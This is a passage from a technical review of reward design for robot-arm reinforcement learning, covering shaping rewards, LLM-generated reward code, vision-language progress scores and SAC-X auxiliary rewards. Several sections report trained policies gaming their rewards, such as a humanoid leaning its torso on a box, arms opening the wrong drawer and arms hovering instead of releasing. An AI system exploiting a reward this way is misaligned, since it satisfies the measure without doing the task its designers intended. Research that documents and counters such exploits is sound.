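This leaves out discounting and any chance of picking up a dropped brick again. With 100 steps left, the thresholds fall to 26% for h = 0.25 and 53% for h = 0.5. With 10 steps left and h = 0.5, the threshold is 100%, so even a perfect stacker gains nothing by letting go. An arm that is still learning estimates p from its own clumsy attempts, so it may stop trying to release the brick long before it is good enough for release to increase its expected reward.

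One remedy is to reward the release itself. Chopra and colleagues give it a higher reward than carrying, and ManiSkill adds a term for opening the gripper and leaving the cube at rest. The banana task does not show whether this works, because the arm never got as far as letting go. Another remedy is to reward the grasp only once. *Beyond Imitation* gives a sparse reward of 0.2 at the moment of a successful grasp and 1 for a successful placement, so holding on earns nothing more. But if every new grasp earned another 0.2, picking up and dropping the object five times would earn as much as placing it. Potential-based shaping, where the extra reward depends on the change in a number assigned to each state, avoids both problems.

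In the third failure, the arm flipped the brick. It could also have earned the grasp reward by placing the brick upside down on the other one, but Krakovna and colleagues note that this would have been harder and would have earned no more shaping reward. Their fuller definition of the intended result also requires the brick's top face to be above its bottom face, and its bottom face to line up with the top of the other brick.

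### What the designer has decided

The stack reward specifies only how the bricks should end up. The full composite reward involves several more design decisions, and the three failures show how a wrong one can stop the arm from doing the task.

| Decision | In the stacking reward | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Order of stages | Reach, grasp, carry, stack | Pushing the brick into a better position first earns nothing extra |
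| Object identity | The arm lifts the first brick and leaves the second | Lifting the second brick earns nothing |
| Reference points | Pinch point, a point on the brick, a place on top of the second brick | The wrong point on the brick made flipping profitable |
| Thresholds | 3 cm of height, and the size of the box around the brick | A low threshold may reward tilting; a high one delays the first reward |
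| Relative worth | 0.125, 0.25, up to 0.5, and 1 | Determines how sure the arm must be before it lets go |

A language model that writes the reward has to make the same decisions. Each decision relies on an assumption about the task that may stop being true when the task changes. For example, if the designer replaces the brick with a taller one, a height threshold that once proved the robot had grasped the brick may no longer do so.

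The best weights can also change during training. A collision penalty may help a robot learn caution early on but later keep it too far from obstacles to finish the task. *Reward Training Wheels* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2025) trained a second network to adjust the weights according to how well the robot was doing. In a simulated off-road driving task, the success rate rose from 34% with weights fixed by experts to 77% with the adjusted ones. Changing the weights at random lowered the success rate to 12%, so varying the weights does not by itself explain the gain.

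The fixed weights also did worse than a conventional non-learning planner, which reached the goal in 53% of trials. In a second task, driving through narrow spaces, adjusting the weights raised the success rate only from 80% to 83%. Both tasks involve wheeled robots, and Wang and colleagues did not test the method on grasping.

### How a change of reward altered a benchmark

Meta-World is a set of 50 simulated tasks for one robot arm, such as opening a drawer or moving an object to a goal. Its designers replaced the original hand-written rewards, now called V1, with a new set called V2, and later papers compared results across the two. McLean, Chatzaroulas and colleagues trained the same algorithms on both in *Meta-World+* (2025).

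The V1 rewards all came from one written for picking up an object and carrying it past a wall, with steps removed for the other tasks. The original rewarded the arm for moving above the object, descending, closing the gripper, rising high enough to clear any wall, moving above the goal and descending, in that order. This approach worked reasonably well on some tasks, but on others an arm could optimise the reward and still almost never succeed.

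For V2, the designers wrote mostly separate rewards for the 50 tasks and tried to avoid any movement that served only the reward and not the success test. Each condition, such as "the gripper is near the object", gives a value between 0 and 1 that approaches 1 as the condition becomes true. Where several conditions must hold together, the program combines them with the Hamacher product:

$$H(a,b) = \frac{ab}{a+b-ab}$$

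If one condition has the value 0.9 and the other 0.1, the result is about 0.10, whereas their average would be 0.5. The arm therefore cannot make up for doing poorly on one condition by doing very well on the other. When one condition fully holds, its value is 1 and the result equals the value of the other, since H(1, b) = b.

The two versions also differ greatly in scale. In the task of moving an object to a goal, V1 rises from slightly below 0 to about 1,200 per step, and V2 from 0 to 10. McLean and colleagues measured the success rates of several algorithms that train a single network on many tasks at once. Three of them show how much the choice of reward mattered:

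| Algorithm | 10 tasks, V1 | 10 tasks, V2 | 50 tasks, V1 | 50 tasks, V2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soft Modularization | 71.4% | 84.9% | 60.6% | 65.8% |
| PaCo | 26.2% | 73.6% | 18.6% | 58.4% |
| MOORE | 61.4% | 83.2% | 61.2% | 65.3% |

The change was large enough to create a false ranking. The MOORE paper reported that its algorithm succeeded on 88.7% of attempts in the 10-task set, compared with 71.8% for Soft Modularization, but it used V2 results for MOORE and V1 results for Soft Modularization. When McLean and colleagues trained both on V2, Soft Modularization was slightly ahead, so MOORE's published advantage came from the reward rather than the algorithm.

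McLean and colleagues attribute most of the improvement to the similar scale of V2's rewards across tasks. A network that estimates Q usually trains on squared errors, so if one task's values are 100 times larger than another's, its errors can count 10,000 times as much. The network then fits the task with larger values at the expense of the other. Consistent with this, the errors in Q were much smaller under V2. However, V2 also changed the structure of the rewards, and no experiment in *Meta-World+* changes only the scale. *Beyond Imitation* avoids differences in scale by dividing each task's dense reward by its maximum possible value.

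The effect also depends on the algorithm. MAML, which trains a policy to adapt quickly to new tasks, did about equally well with both versions. It learns from estimates of how much better an action did than expected, rescaled so that they stay small whatever the size of the reward. RL², another such method, did much worse with V1, probably because it feeds the raw reward back into the network as an input.

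Even scaling every reward by the same factor can affect learning. The V2 designers found that PPO learned much better with a maximum reward of 10 per step than with a maximum of 1. Multiplying every reward by 10 cannot change which behaviour is best, so the difference must come from the learning algorithm.

### When the position is only an estimate

*RARM* (2026) describes a common way to avoid estimating positions for the reward. The designer writes the reward using the simulator's internal data, trains the policy in simulation under varied conditions, and then transfers the policy to the real robot, so the shaping reward is needed only in the simulator. But *Reinforcement Learning without Ground-Truth State* (2019) points out that the designer then cannot use the same reward to improve the policy after the transfer.

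On a real arm, the distance reward can be wrong because of errors in the arm's geometry, the detection of the block or the camera's *calibration*, the measurement of its position and angle relative to the arm. If the camera is 1 m from the block and someone knocks it by 1 degree, the block's estimated position shifts by about 1.7 cm. A 5-degree knock shifts it by almost 9 cm. If "near the block" means within 3 cm, the arm would then earn reward for reaching into empty space.

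Random errors centered on the true position partly cancel out over many steps, so they mainly slow learning. But if the estimate is always 2 cm to the left, the reward peaks in the wrong place, and more training only brings the arm closer to that place.

*The Ingredients of Real-World Robotic Reinforcement Learning* (2020) lists the usual ways to obtain such a reward: build a vision system that detects the objects, write task-specific rules that work on the pixels, or add instruments to every environment. It calls many of these solutions manual and tedious. In one instrumented set-up that *Reinforcement Learning without Ground-Truth State* recounts, a second robot arm under a cloth held the object, so its position was known throughout training. Measuring position does not work for objects such as cloth, food or grain, which have no single position to measure. Popov and colleagues acknowledged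 that a real version of their stacking task might need extra equipment to locate the bricks.

A simpler system may be enough for a single object of a distinctive colour. The real arm in *Real-World Reinforcement Learning of Active Perception Behaviors* finds its target by colour and uses a depth camera to locate it in 3D. Its reward combines the negative distance from the gripper to the target with bonuses for a firm grasp and for lifting the object 7 cm above the robot's base. The bonuses depend on the gripper motor and the height of the hand, not the camera, so an error in the camera's estimate can misdirect the approach but doesn't affect the test of success.

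General-purpose trackers now cover many more objects. *Crossing the Human-Robot Embodiment Gap with Sim-to-Real RL using One Human Demonstration* (2025) uses one, FoundationPose, which estimates an object's position and orientation 30 times a second. It needs a textured 3D model of the object and an outline of it in the first image, and takes about a second to find the object initially. It can lose the object when the object moves fast or is mostly covered, so a separate program compares the outline predicted from the estimate with the one in the camera image and restarts the search if they overlap too little.

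*HARBOR* (2026) reports the same weakness and checks the tracker twice a second. Both systems use the tracker to run a policy, but a shaping reward on a real arm would be exposed to the same errors. At 20 control steps per second, the arm could receive ten wrong rewards before the next check. Tracking is also likely to fail during the grasp, when errors matter most, because the closing gripper covers part of the block.

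*Balance Between Efficient and Effective Learning* measured how much such errors matter. Its method, Dense2Sparse, trains with a dense reward for a fixed number of episodes and then switches to a sparse one. In simulation, a network estimated the position of a 5 cm block from a single fixed camera, with an average error of 1.4 cm, and both the dense reward and the policy used this estimate. In a lifting task, the policy succeeded in 65% of attempts after training with the dense reward alone, 60% with the sparse reward alone, and 99% with the dense reward followed by the sparse one. A policy trained on the dense reward with the block's true position also reached about 99%, so errors in the position estimates, not the dense formula, held the first policy back.

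The "sparse" reward in the lifting task still consists of shaping terms. It gives 1 for touching the block, 1.25 for grasping it and 2.25 for lifting it. These terms depend on contact and height instead of the estimated distance, so part of the benefit may come from replacing a poor measurement with better ones rather than from making the reward rarer.

In a simpler reaching task, the researchers made the position estimate worse by moving the camera 5 and then 10 degrees without retraining the network that produced the estimate. The success rate of policies trained with only the sparse reward fell from 95% to 50% and then 33%. Their reward was still correct, but they received the wrong position as an input. Dense2Sparse still succeeded in 100% of attempts at both angles. This is probably because the dense reward brought the arm close enough to touch the block by chance, and the sparse reward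 then taught it to correct for the constant shift in the estimate. An arm trained only on the dense reward does not learn that correction, because its reward is always computed from the shifted position.

These results come from three training runs per method, all in simulation, and performance with the dense or sparse reward alone varied widely between runs. The designer also has to set the switching time by hand. Most importantly, the method assumes a reliable test of whether the arm has completed the task. That test was always accurate in the simulator but may make errors on a real robot, and after the switch the policy has no other reward to learn from.

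## Shaping rewards written or scored by large models

Large models can replace hand-design of shaping rewards in two ways. A language model can write the shaping reward as code, which computes the reward from object positions as a hand-written formula does. A vision-language model can instead score the task's progress from video of the robot. This removes the need for object positions, but the reward then depends on how well the model interprets images.

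### A language model writes the code

Ma, Liang and colleagues (2023), in *Eureka*, set the pattern that later systems follow. Their program used GPT-4 and ran this loop:

1. The program gives the language model a description of the task and the simulator's source code, without any existing reward. The code shows which quantities a reward can use, such as the positions of the fingertips and the object.
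2. The model writes 16 reward functions. Some crash, but in every environment at least one of the first 16 ran.
3. PPO trains a separate policy on each function in a fast simulator.
4. A *fitness function* that comes with the task, such as the success rate, scores each policy.
5. The program sends the best reward function back to the model, with a written record of how the fitness and each term of the reward changed during training. The model then writes 16 revised versions.

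Ma and colleagues ran five searches of five rounds each per task, for a total of up to 400 training runs per task. When the feedback contained only the fitness values, the average score on one set of nine tasks fell by 28.6%.

Eureka's generated rewards did at least as well as the benchmarks' human-written rewards on 24 of 29 simulated tasks. The training settings suited the human rewards, so they gave Eureka no advantage. However, Eureka selected its best reward from hundreds of candidates using the same fitness function that graded the final policies, while each task had only one human reward. The result is therefore stronger evidence that automated search outperforms one expert's formula than that GPT-4 understands rewards better than the expert. When Ma and colleagues started the search from the human reward, the result outperformed both the human reward and the ordinary search. They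 suggest that people know which quantities matter but are less good at combining them.

The search keeps a reward if the resulting policy scores well, whether or not each term makes sense. In one of the printed examples, a robot hand has to turn an object to a target angle. The first draft adds the distance d between the object and the nearest fingertip as a positive term, which rewards the hand for staying away. A later version replaces this with exp(−10d), which rewards closeness, and adds a penalty for spinning the object faster than 0.5. But this penalty shrinks as the object spins faster, from 0.2 just above the limit to 0.016 at twice the limit.

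### Later searches

Eureka builds each round on the best reward from the previous round, so a bad round can lose a good design. *RF-Agent* (Gao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) arranges the candidate rewards in a tree, so the search can return to an earlier branch. *R2E* (Chang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) keeps the five best rewards found so far and uses separate prompts for new ideas, cautious repairs and combinations of good rewards.

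Chang and colleagues compared the methods on 14 tasks, using the language model Qwen3-Max throughout. Their system had the highest average success rate on all eight two-handed tasks. For the other six, they rescaled each score so that a sparse reward gets 0 and the human-written reward gets 1. The last two columns below are calculated from their results.

| Reward | Average of six tasks | Cabinet task | Average of the other five |
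|---|---|---|---|
| Human-written | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Eureka | 1.46 | 3.10 | 1.13 |
| RF-Agent | 2.15 | 6.63 | 1.26 |
| R²E | 2.49 | 8.13 | 1.36 |

Most of the apparent gain comes from one task, in which an arm opens a cabinet. The human reward scores only 0.12 on this task before rescaling and R²E scores 1.00, so the ratio is very large. The ranking is the same on the other five tasks, but the differences are much smaller.

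The choice of language model can matter more than the search method. Gao and colleagues found that, across seven tasks, replacing GPT-4o-mini with the larger GPT-4o raised Eureka's average from 0.63 to 2.00 and RF-Agent's from 1.70 to 2.68. These averages also include the cabinet task.

In *Reward Design Agent for Reinforcement Learning*, Lee, Subramanian and colleagues (2026) tested their system on 12 tabletop tasks from ManiSkill, which are the tasks closest to the arm and block. With GPT-5 writing the code, the system averaged a 90% success rate, compared with 87% for Eureka, 74% for the human-written dense rewards and 17% for a sparse reward. Their system was the only method that learned to plug in a charger.

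### What generated code still needs

Generated reward code needs a source for the positions it uses. *Robometer* (Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues, 2026) points out that most systems that generate such code assume access to simulator data that a real robot lacks, so using the code on a real arm still requires state estimation.

The search also needs many training runs, so in practice it has to happen in simulation. RF-Agent tried 80 rewards per task in one simulator and 512 in another. Hertweck and colleagues' real arm took six days to learn to lift a block, so testing 80 rewards on it one after another would take about 16 months.

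*Leveraging LLMs for reward function design in reinforcement learning control tasks* (2025) calls it a serious limitation that Eureka can refine a reward but cannot decide what good performance is. A person has to define success, but can do so without writing a formula. Ma and colleagues taught a simulated humanoid to run by having a person describe in words what was wrong with each attempt. Most of 20 viewers preferred the resulting gait to the faster one produced by the automatic search.

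### Exploits of generated code

If the measure of success is too loose, the search can favour rewards that produce unwanted behaviour. Lee, Subramanian and colleagues told a simulated humanoid to walk up to a package, stand behind it and push it to a target while maintaining contact. The benchmark checks only whether the package arrives. The robot threw the package when trained with Eureka's reward, and it also failed to push it as instructed when trained with the human-written reward.

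Their own system had a similar problem at first. Within two rounds the robot delivered the box every time, but by leaning its torso on it. The reward for moving the box forward outweighed the reward for touching it with both hands. Given the videos, GPT-5 identified the weak hand contact and rewrote the code so that forward motion counted only in proportion to the weaker hand's contact. Human designers use the same kind of gate. The average rating for following the instruction rose from 0.30 to 0.68 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.28 for Eureka.

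On two test tasks, adding this video review to Eureka raised GPT-4.1's rating from 0.35 to 0.82 and the success rate from 55% to 83%. The video review also replaces the fitness function, since the system keeps the reward whose videos GPT-5 scores highest. GPT-4.1 and GPT-5 may share blind spots, since both are OpenAI models. The success rates avoid this problem because they come from the simulator.

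Video review did not solve every conflict between stages. In a basketball task, the reward for catching the ball still discouraged the robot from throwing it, much as Popov and colleagues' grasp reward discouraged their arm from releasing its brick.

In *When LLM Reward Design Fails*, Wang, Tang and colleagues (2026) examined reward code that a language model wrote in one attempt, mostly for small grid worlds. They found two common faults: the agent can collect large amounts of shaping reward without finishing the task, which they call *reward flooding*, or the code misreads the simulator's variables. A faulty reward can be worse than none. In one world where the agent must cross a gap in lava, the success rate fell from 64% without shaping to 38% with the generated reward.

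Wang, Tang and colleagues then ran short training trials and sent the results back to the model with a description of the suspected fault. In an environment where the agent has to find a key and open a door, the success rate reached 98%, compared with 2% without shaping. But much of the benefit came from giving the model a list of common faults. When the first prompt already contained that list, none of six comparisons showed a statistically reliable gain from the feedback. Generating four candidates and choosing between them also did about as well.

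### Training a model to score progress

A progress model takes an instruction and video frames and returns a number, so it doesn't need positions or simulator code, but it does need training examples with progress labels. Liang and colleagues trained Robometer on over a million recordings from 21 types of robot, along with videos of people. In a successful demonstration of T frames, frame t gets the label t/T. The label rises by the same amount every frame, so a pause counts as much as a useful movement.

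Failed attempts have no such natural label. Robometer learns from them by predicting which of two videos shows the better attempt. Liang and colleagues also train it on parts of successful videos played backwards, with progress labels that fall over time, and on videos paired with instructions for other tasks, for which the correct progress is 0.

*RoboReward* (Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues, 2026) also makes failure examples from successful ones by changing the instruction or cutting the video short. Its model gives one score from 1 to 5 at the end of an attempt, so it rewards partial success but does not guide each movement.

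In *DenseReward*, Fang, Dong and colleagues (2026) made a simulated arm fail on purpose, because a shortened video of a success never shows a missed grasp or a dropped object. A program planned each attempt in five phases (reach, grasp, lift, move and place). It caused collisions by turning off collision avoidance, missed grasps by shifting the target so that the gripper closed on air, and drops by rotating the gripper at random while it carried the object. The progress label rises through the phases and falls after a failure. Automatic checks discarded attempts that did not fail as intended, such as a shifted grasp that still caught the object.

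The full dataset has 26,579 episodes, including 12,481 from this simulator and 2,986 from real robots in the DROID dataset. Only 255 of the simulated episodes are labelled as showing a recovery from a failure, although a robot that learns by trial and error needs a reward for such recoveries.

### How accurate the scores are

Fang and colleagues measured the average absolute difference between each model's score and the label, both on a scale from 0 to 1.

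| Model | All test data | Real robots (DROID) |
|---|---|---|
| DenseReward | 0.081 | 0.259 |
| RoboReward-8B | 0.230 | 0.484 |
| Qwen3-VL-4B (general-purpose) | 0.289 | 0.532 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B (general-purpose) | 0.293 | 0.538 |
| Robometer | 0.366 | 0.521 |

The comparison favours DenseReward because its training data came from the same sources as the test data. The other models were not trained on its labelling rules, such as how far the score should fall after a collision, and RoboReward was built to score whole attempts. Training DenseReward without the failed attempts is a better test of the method, and it raised the model's error from 0.081 to 0.131.

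The error on real robots is large. For comparison, a model that always predicted 0.5 would have an average error of 0.25 if the labels were spread evenly between 0 and 1.

Fang and colleagues tested whether the scores could guide a simulated arm. At each step, the simulator tried 26 small movements in different directions, staying still, and one change of the gripper. The model scored the image after each, and the arm carried out the highest-scoring action. The gripper's closest distance to the object over 15 steps averaged 23 cm with DenseReward, and 27 cm and 30 cm with the two sizes of RoboReward. The arm could move at least 5 cm per step, so it could have travelled at least 75 cm in total. DenseReward guided the arm somewhat better, but the arm usually did not reach the object, and the test did not measure grasping.

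### Policies trained on progress scores

The most direct evidence comes from real arms. Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues fine-tuned a pretrained policy on two tasks, using a different source of reward each time, and tested each result in 20 trials:

| Task | Before | Human reward | RoboReward-8B | Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Move a toy monkey onto a towel | 5% | 75% | 50% | 10% |
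| Open a drawer | 10% | 90% | 80% | 45% |

The human gave 1 for success and 0 otherwise, while the models gave scores from 1 to 5. RoboReward was the more accurate model on the benchmark of Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues, and it trained better policies. In their simulations, accuracy and policy success had a correlation of 0.83.

Fang and colleagues added DenseReward to a separate reward for completing the task. On a real arm, the success rate at stacking cups was 80% with DenseReward and 60% without it, and the rates for putting a ball in a basket were 70% and 40%. Each rate comes from only 10 trials. Across both tasks, the arm succeeded in 15 of 20 trials with DenseReward and 10 of 20 without it. Chance alone would produce a difference at least this large about one time in five. In simulation, adding DenseReward gave results similar to or better than the sparse reward alone. For the simulated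 tasks, they scaled the progress scores to add up to at most 1 per episode, the same as the reward for success, so that hovering near the goal could not earn more than finishing.

*Large Reward Models* (2026) uses progress scores more cautiously. Its robots made 60 real attempts at each task, and the policy then learned to imitate the high-scoring ones, with extra copies of the best in the training data. Since the policy does not keep collecting new attempts to raise its score, it has less opportunity to exploit errors in the reward model, but it can still imitate an attempt that wrongly got a high score.

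### Exploits of learned scores

*Same Trajectory, Contradictory Rewards (RoboRMBench)* (2026) reports that vision-language reward models can give contradictory rewards to the same robot attempt when the instruction is reworded.

Training on progress scores also increased the wrong-drawer failures that Luo and colleagues found with Robometer's success probability. Training on RoboReward-8B raised correct openings by 5.9 percentage points and wrong-drawer failures by 11.6. Robometer's published method, which rewards predicted progress at each step, raised correct openings by 5.7 points and wrong-drawer failures by 11.1.

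Luo and colleagues explain this with a standard result for training that penalises a policy for moving too far from its starting point. If the starting policy π₀ produces an attempt τ with some probability, the best policy under the penalty produces it with probability

$$\pi(\tau) \propto \pi_0(\tau)\, e^{r(\tau)/\beta}$$

where r is the score and β is the strength of the penalty. When β is large, a type of outcome becomes more common if its average score is above the average for all attempts. RoboReward's average was 0.95 for successes, 0.95 for wrong-drawer failures and 0.79 overall, so training increased both. Robometer's training with mismatched instructions should have prevented this, but it still scored opening the middle drawer above opening the upper one when the instruction named the upper one. Luo and colleagues recommend training on examples in which the robot does the right action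 to the wrong object.

In a second task, the arm had to stack a bright red cube and ignore another cube of a similar red. Robometer gave higher scores to stacks when the cube came from one of the two starting positions. When the wrong cube started there, training raised the rate of wrong stacks from 20% to 69%. When the cubes swapped places, training eliminated wrong stacks, so testing only that layout would have missed the problem.

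Several simple remedies failed. Training more gently only slowed the increase in wrong-drawer failures. Subtracting the score for an instruction that named the wrong drawer did not help, because wrong-drawer failures still scored higher than successes after the subtraction. Giving no reward whenever another drawer moved also failed, because successful attempts often nudged the other drawers.

Redrawing the scene with all other objects back in their starting positions worked for the cubes, as it had for the drawers. Wrong stacks fell from 20% to 0% and successes rose from 19% to 82%. On the real arm, policies trained this way in simulation opened the wrong drawer in 10.8% of trials, less than half the rate of policies trained with the ordinary Robometer score. But redrawing the scene requires the position data that a progress model was meant to replace.

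## Rewarding deliberate changes in sensor readings

Shaping rewards and progress scores both measure how close the robot is to finishing, which requires either object positions or a model that judges images well. Another approach rewards the arm for deliberately changing its sensor readings, whether or not that helps finish the task. The arm should then lift the block by accident sooner than it would by moving at random, which gives the lifting policy a success to learn from.

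### One policy for each reward

Riedmiller and colleagues turned this idea into a method called Scheduled Auxiliary Control, or SAC-X. Every auxiliary reward has its own policy, the intention, and the task reward has one too. Training repeats three steps:

1. A scheduler picks a policy, which controls the arm for a fixed part of the episode, and then picks the next one. In the simulated experiments, an episode lasted 360 steps (18 seconds) and the scheduler chose twice.
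2. At every step, the program computes all the rewards, whichever policy is in control, and stores them in a shared replay buffer with the observation and the action.
3. Every policy trains on all the data in the buffer, using its own reward.

Suppose the policy for touching is in control and a finger knocks the block sideways. The stored step also contains a reward for moving the block, so the policy for moving learns from it too. If the block ends up in the air by chance, the policy for lifting gets its first successful example even though it wasn't in control.

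Learning from another policy's data needs a correction when the estimate of Q looks several steps ahead, because the later actions may be ones that the learning policy would never take. SAC-X uses an algorithm called Retrace, which multiplies the influence of later steps by this factor for each action along the way:

$$c = \min\left(1, \frac{\pi(a \mid s)}{b(a \mid s)}\right)$$

Here π is the probability that the learning policy assigns to the action, and b is the probability that the policy in control assigned to it. If the lifting policy would almost never make a move, c is close to 0, so what happened after that move hardly affects the lifting policy's estimate.

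The scheduler can be random, a version called SAC-U, or learned, a version called SAC-Q. The learned scheduler keeps a table of the average task return R that followed each choice, given the earlier choices in the episode. It picks policy i with probability

$$P(i) = \frac{e^{R_i/\eta}}{\sum_j e^{R_j/\eta}}$$

where a smaller η makes it favour the best choice more strongly. With two policies, average returns of 2 and 0, and η = 1, it picks the better one 88% of the time. Before the first success every average is 0, so SAC-Q also chooses at random. It therefore does nothing to bring about the first success, but speeds up learning afterwards.

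Random scheduling is useful because a policy for moving the block leaves the hand beside it, so the next policy starts from a position that random motion would rarely reach. Popov and colleagues got a similar benefit by starting episodes partway through the task, but they needed a controller that could already do the task.

### Stacking and tidying blocks

The first test was to stack a 5 cm cube on a larger block. Riedmiller and colleagues used 13 auxiliary rewards, ran 36 simulated arms in parallel, and repeated each experiment five times.

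| Method | Policy in control | Result |
|---|---|---|
| DDPG, a standard off-policy algorithm | A single policy trained on the stacking reward | Never learned |
| All intentions trained, no scheduling | Always the stacking policy | Learned late and unreliably |
| SAC-U | Chosen at random | Learned in every run, after about 5,000 episodes per arm |
| SAC-Q | Chosen by the learned scheduler | Learned sooner, with slightly better final performance |

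In the version without scheduling, only the stacking policy controlled the arm, but it shared the first layers of its network with the other policies, so training on touching and moving could still influence it. Riedmiller and colleagues think this is why it learned at all. Letting the other policies control the arm too made learning much faster and more reliable.

SAC-U still used 180,000 episodes, 5,000 on each of 36 arms, which is equivalent to more than five weeks of continuous motion for a single arm. Training took even longer with camera images instead of block positions in the observations, but the arm learned the same behaviour.

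The same 13 rewards also worked when a banana-shaped object replaced the cube, a change that would probably require new thresholds and reference points in a shaping reward. Both schedulers succeeded, and the learned one had a clearer advantage than with the cube. In another experiment, the arm had to learn to stack the blocks in either order, which took only 2,500 more episodes per arm. If the blocks started stacked in the wrong order, the trained policy took them apart and rebuilt the stack.

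The hardest test added a box with a lid. It used 15 auxiliary rewards and four task rewards, one for opening the box, one for putting each of the two blocks inside, and one for having both inside at once. Only SAC-Q learned to put both blocks in the box. SAC-U managed one block, and the methods without scheduling failed. However, opening the box and putting in a single block are steps towards putting in two, so the task rewards themselves guided the arm through part of the sequence.

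### Auxiliary rewards that name objects

Only two of the 13 auxiliary rewards depend purely on the robot's own sensors. They reward the fingers for touching something and for touching nothing. The other 11 refer to objects:

- Two reward the speed of a particular block.
- One is for bringing the blocks' centres within 10 cm of each other.
- Four are for placing the cube above, below, to the left or to the right of the larger block.
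- Four combine one of those positions with closeness.

The reward for "above and close" is 1 when the whole cube is higher than the whole of the larger block and their centres are within 10 cm. A finished stack meets this condition, as does a cube that the gripper holds just over the block. An arm that has learned this intention only has to lower the cube and let go to finish the stack. The reward therefore contains much the same task knowledge as Popov and colleagues' carrying term, but the stacking policy earns nothing for hovering because it trains on the stacking reward alone.

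The experiment on a real arm relied on task knowledge too. The arm learned to lift a block in about 1,200 episodes, or 10 hours, and then succeeded in all of about 50 trials. An arm with a true success rate of 94% would have about a one in 20 chance of the same result. The arm had no touch sensors, so the auxiliary rewards were for opening the fingers, closing them and bringing the hand close to the block. Riedmiller and colleagues added the closeness reward, which rose smoothly as the distance shrank, to shorten training. The lifting reward also rose with the block's height, up to 7.5 cm. This result supports training separate policies on shared data, but the arm still needed an estimate of the block's position.

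Vezzani, Neunert and colleagues (2020), in *What, not how*, used SAC-X on a real arm for a harder task, picking up a peg with a star-shaped tip and inserting it into a matching hole. They wrote seven rewards, for reaching the peg, opening the gripper, grasping, lifting, moving the tip close to the hole, aligning the peg with the hole's direction, and inserting it. When they averaged these into one shaping reward, a single policy learned to reach the peg and push it close to the hole, but got no further in simulation or on the real arm. When they gave each reward its own policy, the real arm made its first insertion after about 5,000 episodes, or five days. After 21,000 episodes, it succeeded in 85% of attempts if the tip started in the right orientation and 73% if the arm had to turn it first.

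No reward was specifically for turning the tip, and the gripper could not roll the peg while holding it. The arm learned to drop the peg onto the sloping sides of the basket until it landed the right way round. It also learned to flip the peg by poking it, but gradually stopped because the force often ended the episode early.

Vezzani and colleagues then trained a new policy from scratch with the recorded data already in its buffer. The policy made its first insertion after only 500 new episodes and eventually succeeded in 90% of attempts. Data collected by auxiliary policies can thus be reused to train a new policy.

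The comparison with the single shaping reward is not entirely fair, since the SAC-X version also used a different network structure. The averaged reward also rewarded both opening and closing the gripper, although removing the term for opening did not help. Vezzani and colleagues accept that a better shaping reward might have worked, but testing each one on the real arm could take days or weeks. Their auxiliary rewards also depended on state estimation, for which they tracked printed markers on the peg with three cameras.

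### Rewards without object positions

Hertweck and colleagues kept the structure of SAC-X but replaced the rewards about objects with what they call *simple sensor intentions*. The designer first reduces each sensor to a single number z with a known minimum and maximum. A joint angle or a touch sensor already provides such a number. The designer then rewards the arm either for bringing z to a chosen value ẑ, called the set point, or for changing it in a chosen direction:

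$$r_{\text{set}} = 1 - \frac{|z_t - \hat z|}{z_{\max} - z_{\min}} \qquad\qquad r_{\text{change}} = \alpha\,\frac{z_t - z_{t-1}}{z_{\max} - z_{\min}}$$

In the experiments, ẑ was always the minimum or the maximum, so each reading had two policies, one trained to lower it and one trained to raise it. The second formula is the one already given for the block's colour, applied to any reading. It also gives two policies, one for each sign of α.

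The set-point reward depends on the sensor reading at each step, while the change reward depends on how much the reading changes. If readings range from 0 to 100 and the set point is 100, the set-point reward gives an arm 0.4 per step while the reading is 40 and 1 per step once it reaches 100. The change reward gives the arm a total of 0.6 for moving the reading from 40 to 100, and nothing for keeping it there. Hertweck and colleagues therefore scaled up the change reward so that a policy in control for 200 steps could earn about as much under either formula. Both worked about equally well for learning to lift a block in simulation.

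A camera image has thousands of values, and a pair of policies for each would be far too many. Hertweck and colleagues reduce the image to two numbers:

1. The program keeps only the pixels within a chosen colour range, which gives a black-and-white mask.
2. It marks every column of the image that contains at least one of these pixels. The average position of the marked columns is the horizontal reading.
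3. It does the same with the rows to get the vertical reading.

If no pixel matches, the program keeps the last known reading, so a block that disappears from view produces no sudden reward.

The formula printed in the paper divides by the width of the image instead of the number of marked columns, as described above. Suppose the image is 64 pixels wide and the block covers columns 30 to 34. The average position is 32, but the formula gives 2.5. If the block moves towards the camera and covers columns 28 to 36, the average is still 32, but the formula gives 4.5, so an engineer who copied it would reward the arm for making the block look bigger.

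### Lifting, stacking and catching

| Task | Auxiliary rewards | Scheduler | Experience |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lift, simulated | Change in the colour's position (4) | Random | About 4,000 episodes on each of 64 arms |
| Stack, simulated | Set points for the colours' positions | Random | About 20,000 episodes on each of 64 arms |
| Lift, real | Change in the colour's position (4), touch on and off (2) | Learned | About 9,000 episodes, 6 days |
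| Ball-in-a-Cup, real | Change in the colour's position (4) | Learned | About 4,000 episodes, 3 days |

In the simulated lifting task, each arm first received some reward for shifting the colour after about 500 episodes. Contact with the block became stronger after about 1,000, and deliberate lifting appeared after about 2,000. One of the four policies was of little use because its goal was to lower the block in the image, and the block usually lay at the bottom of the basket already. The arm still learned to lift.

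Learning to stack took 1.28 million episodes in total. With three policies per episode and 200 steps for each, a single arm would need more than 14 months of continuous motion. Hertweck and colleagues chose faster training over using less data in simulation, so a real arm might need less time. They suggest that running several policies in a row eventually produces an accidental stack, from which the stacking policy can learn. The arm never learned to stack without the auxiliary rewards.

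The real arm needed far fewer episodes to learn to lift than the simulated arms did in total, but its set-up differed in several ways. It used the learned scheduler, and during exploration it repeated each action up to 20 times, which produces longer movements than choosing a new action at every step. It was also rewarded for switching the touch sensor on and off. The "on" reward covers half of the test for a successful lift, which requires an active touch sensor. No experiment tested these differences separately, but the simulated arms learned to lift without touch rewards, so those rewards are not essential.

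The real arm first pushed the block around, then learned to move it to the sides of the basket. After its first rewards for touch, it quickly learned to grasp and lift the block. The program combined the colour rewards from two cameras at right angles, so the arm earned the full reward only if the block moved the right way in both images. This made the reward less sensitive to errors in either camera.

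Ball-in-a-Cup requires the arm to time a swing instead of closing a gripper. With the same kind of colour rewards as for the block, the arm learned to move the ball deliberately. After the first accidental catches, it learned the task quickly. However, Hertweck and colleagues had designed the equipment to suit the colour reading. They limited the joints so that the ball and cup always stayed in view, and attached a woven net to the cup so that the cameras could see the ball inside it. A hand-written program also swung the ball free between episodes.

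### Changing the reading without moving the block

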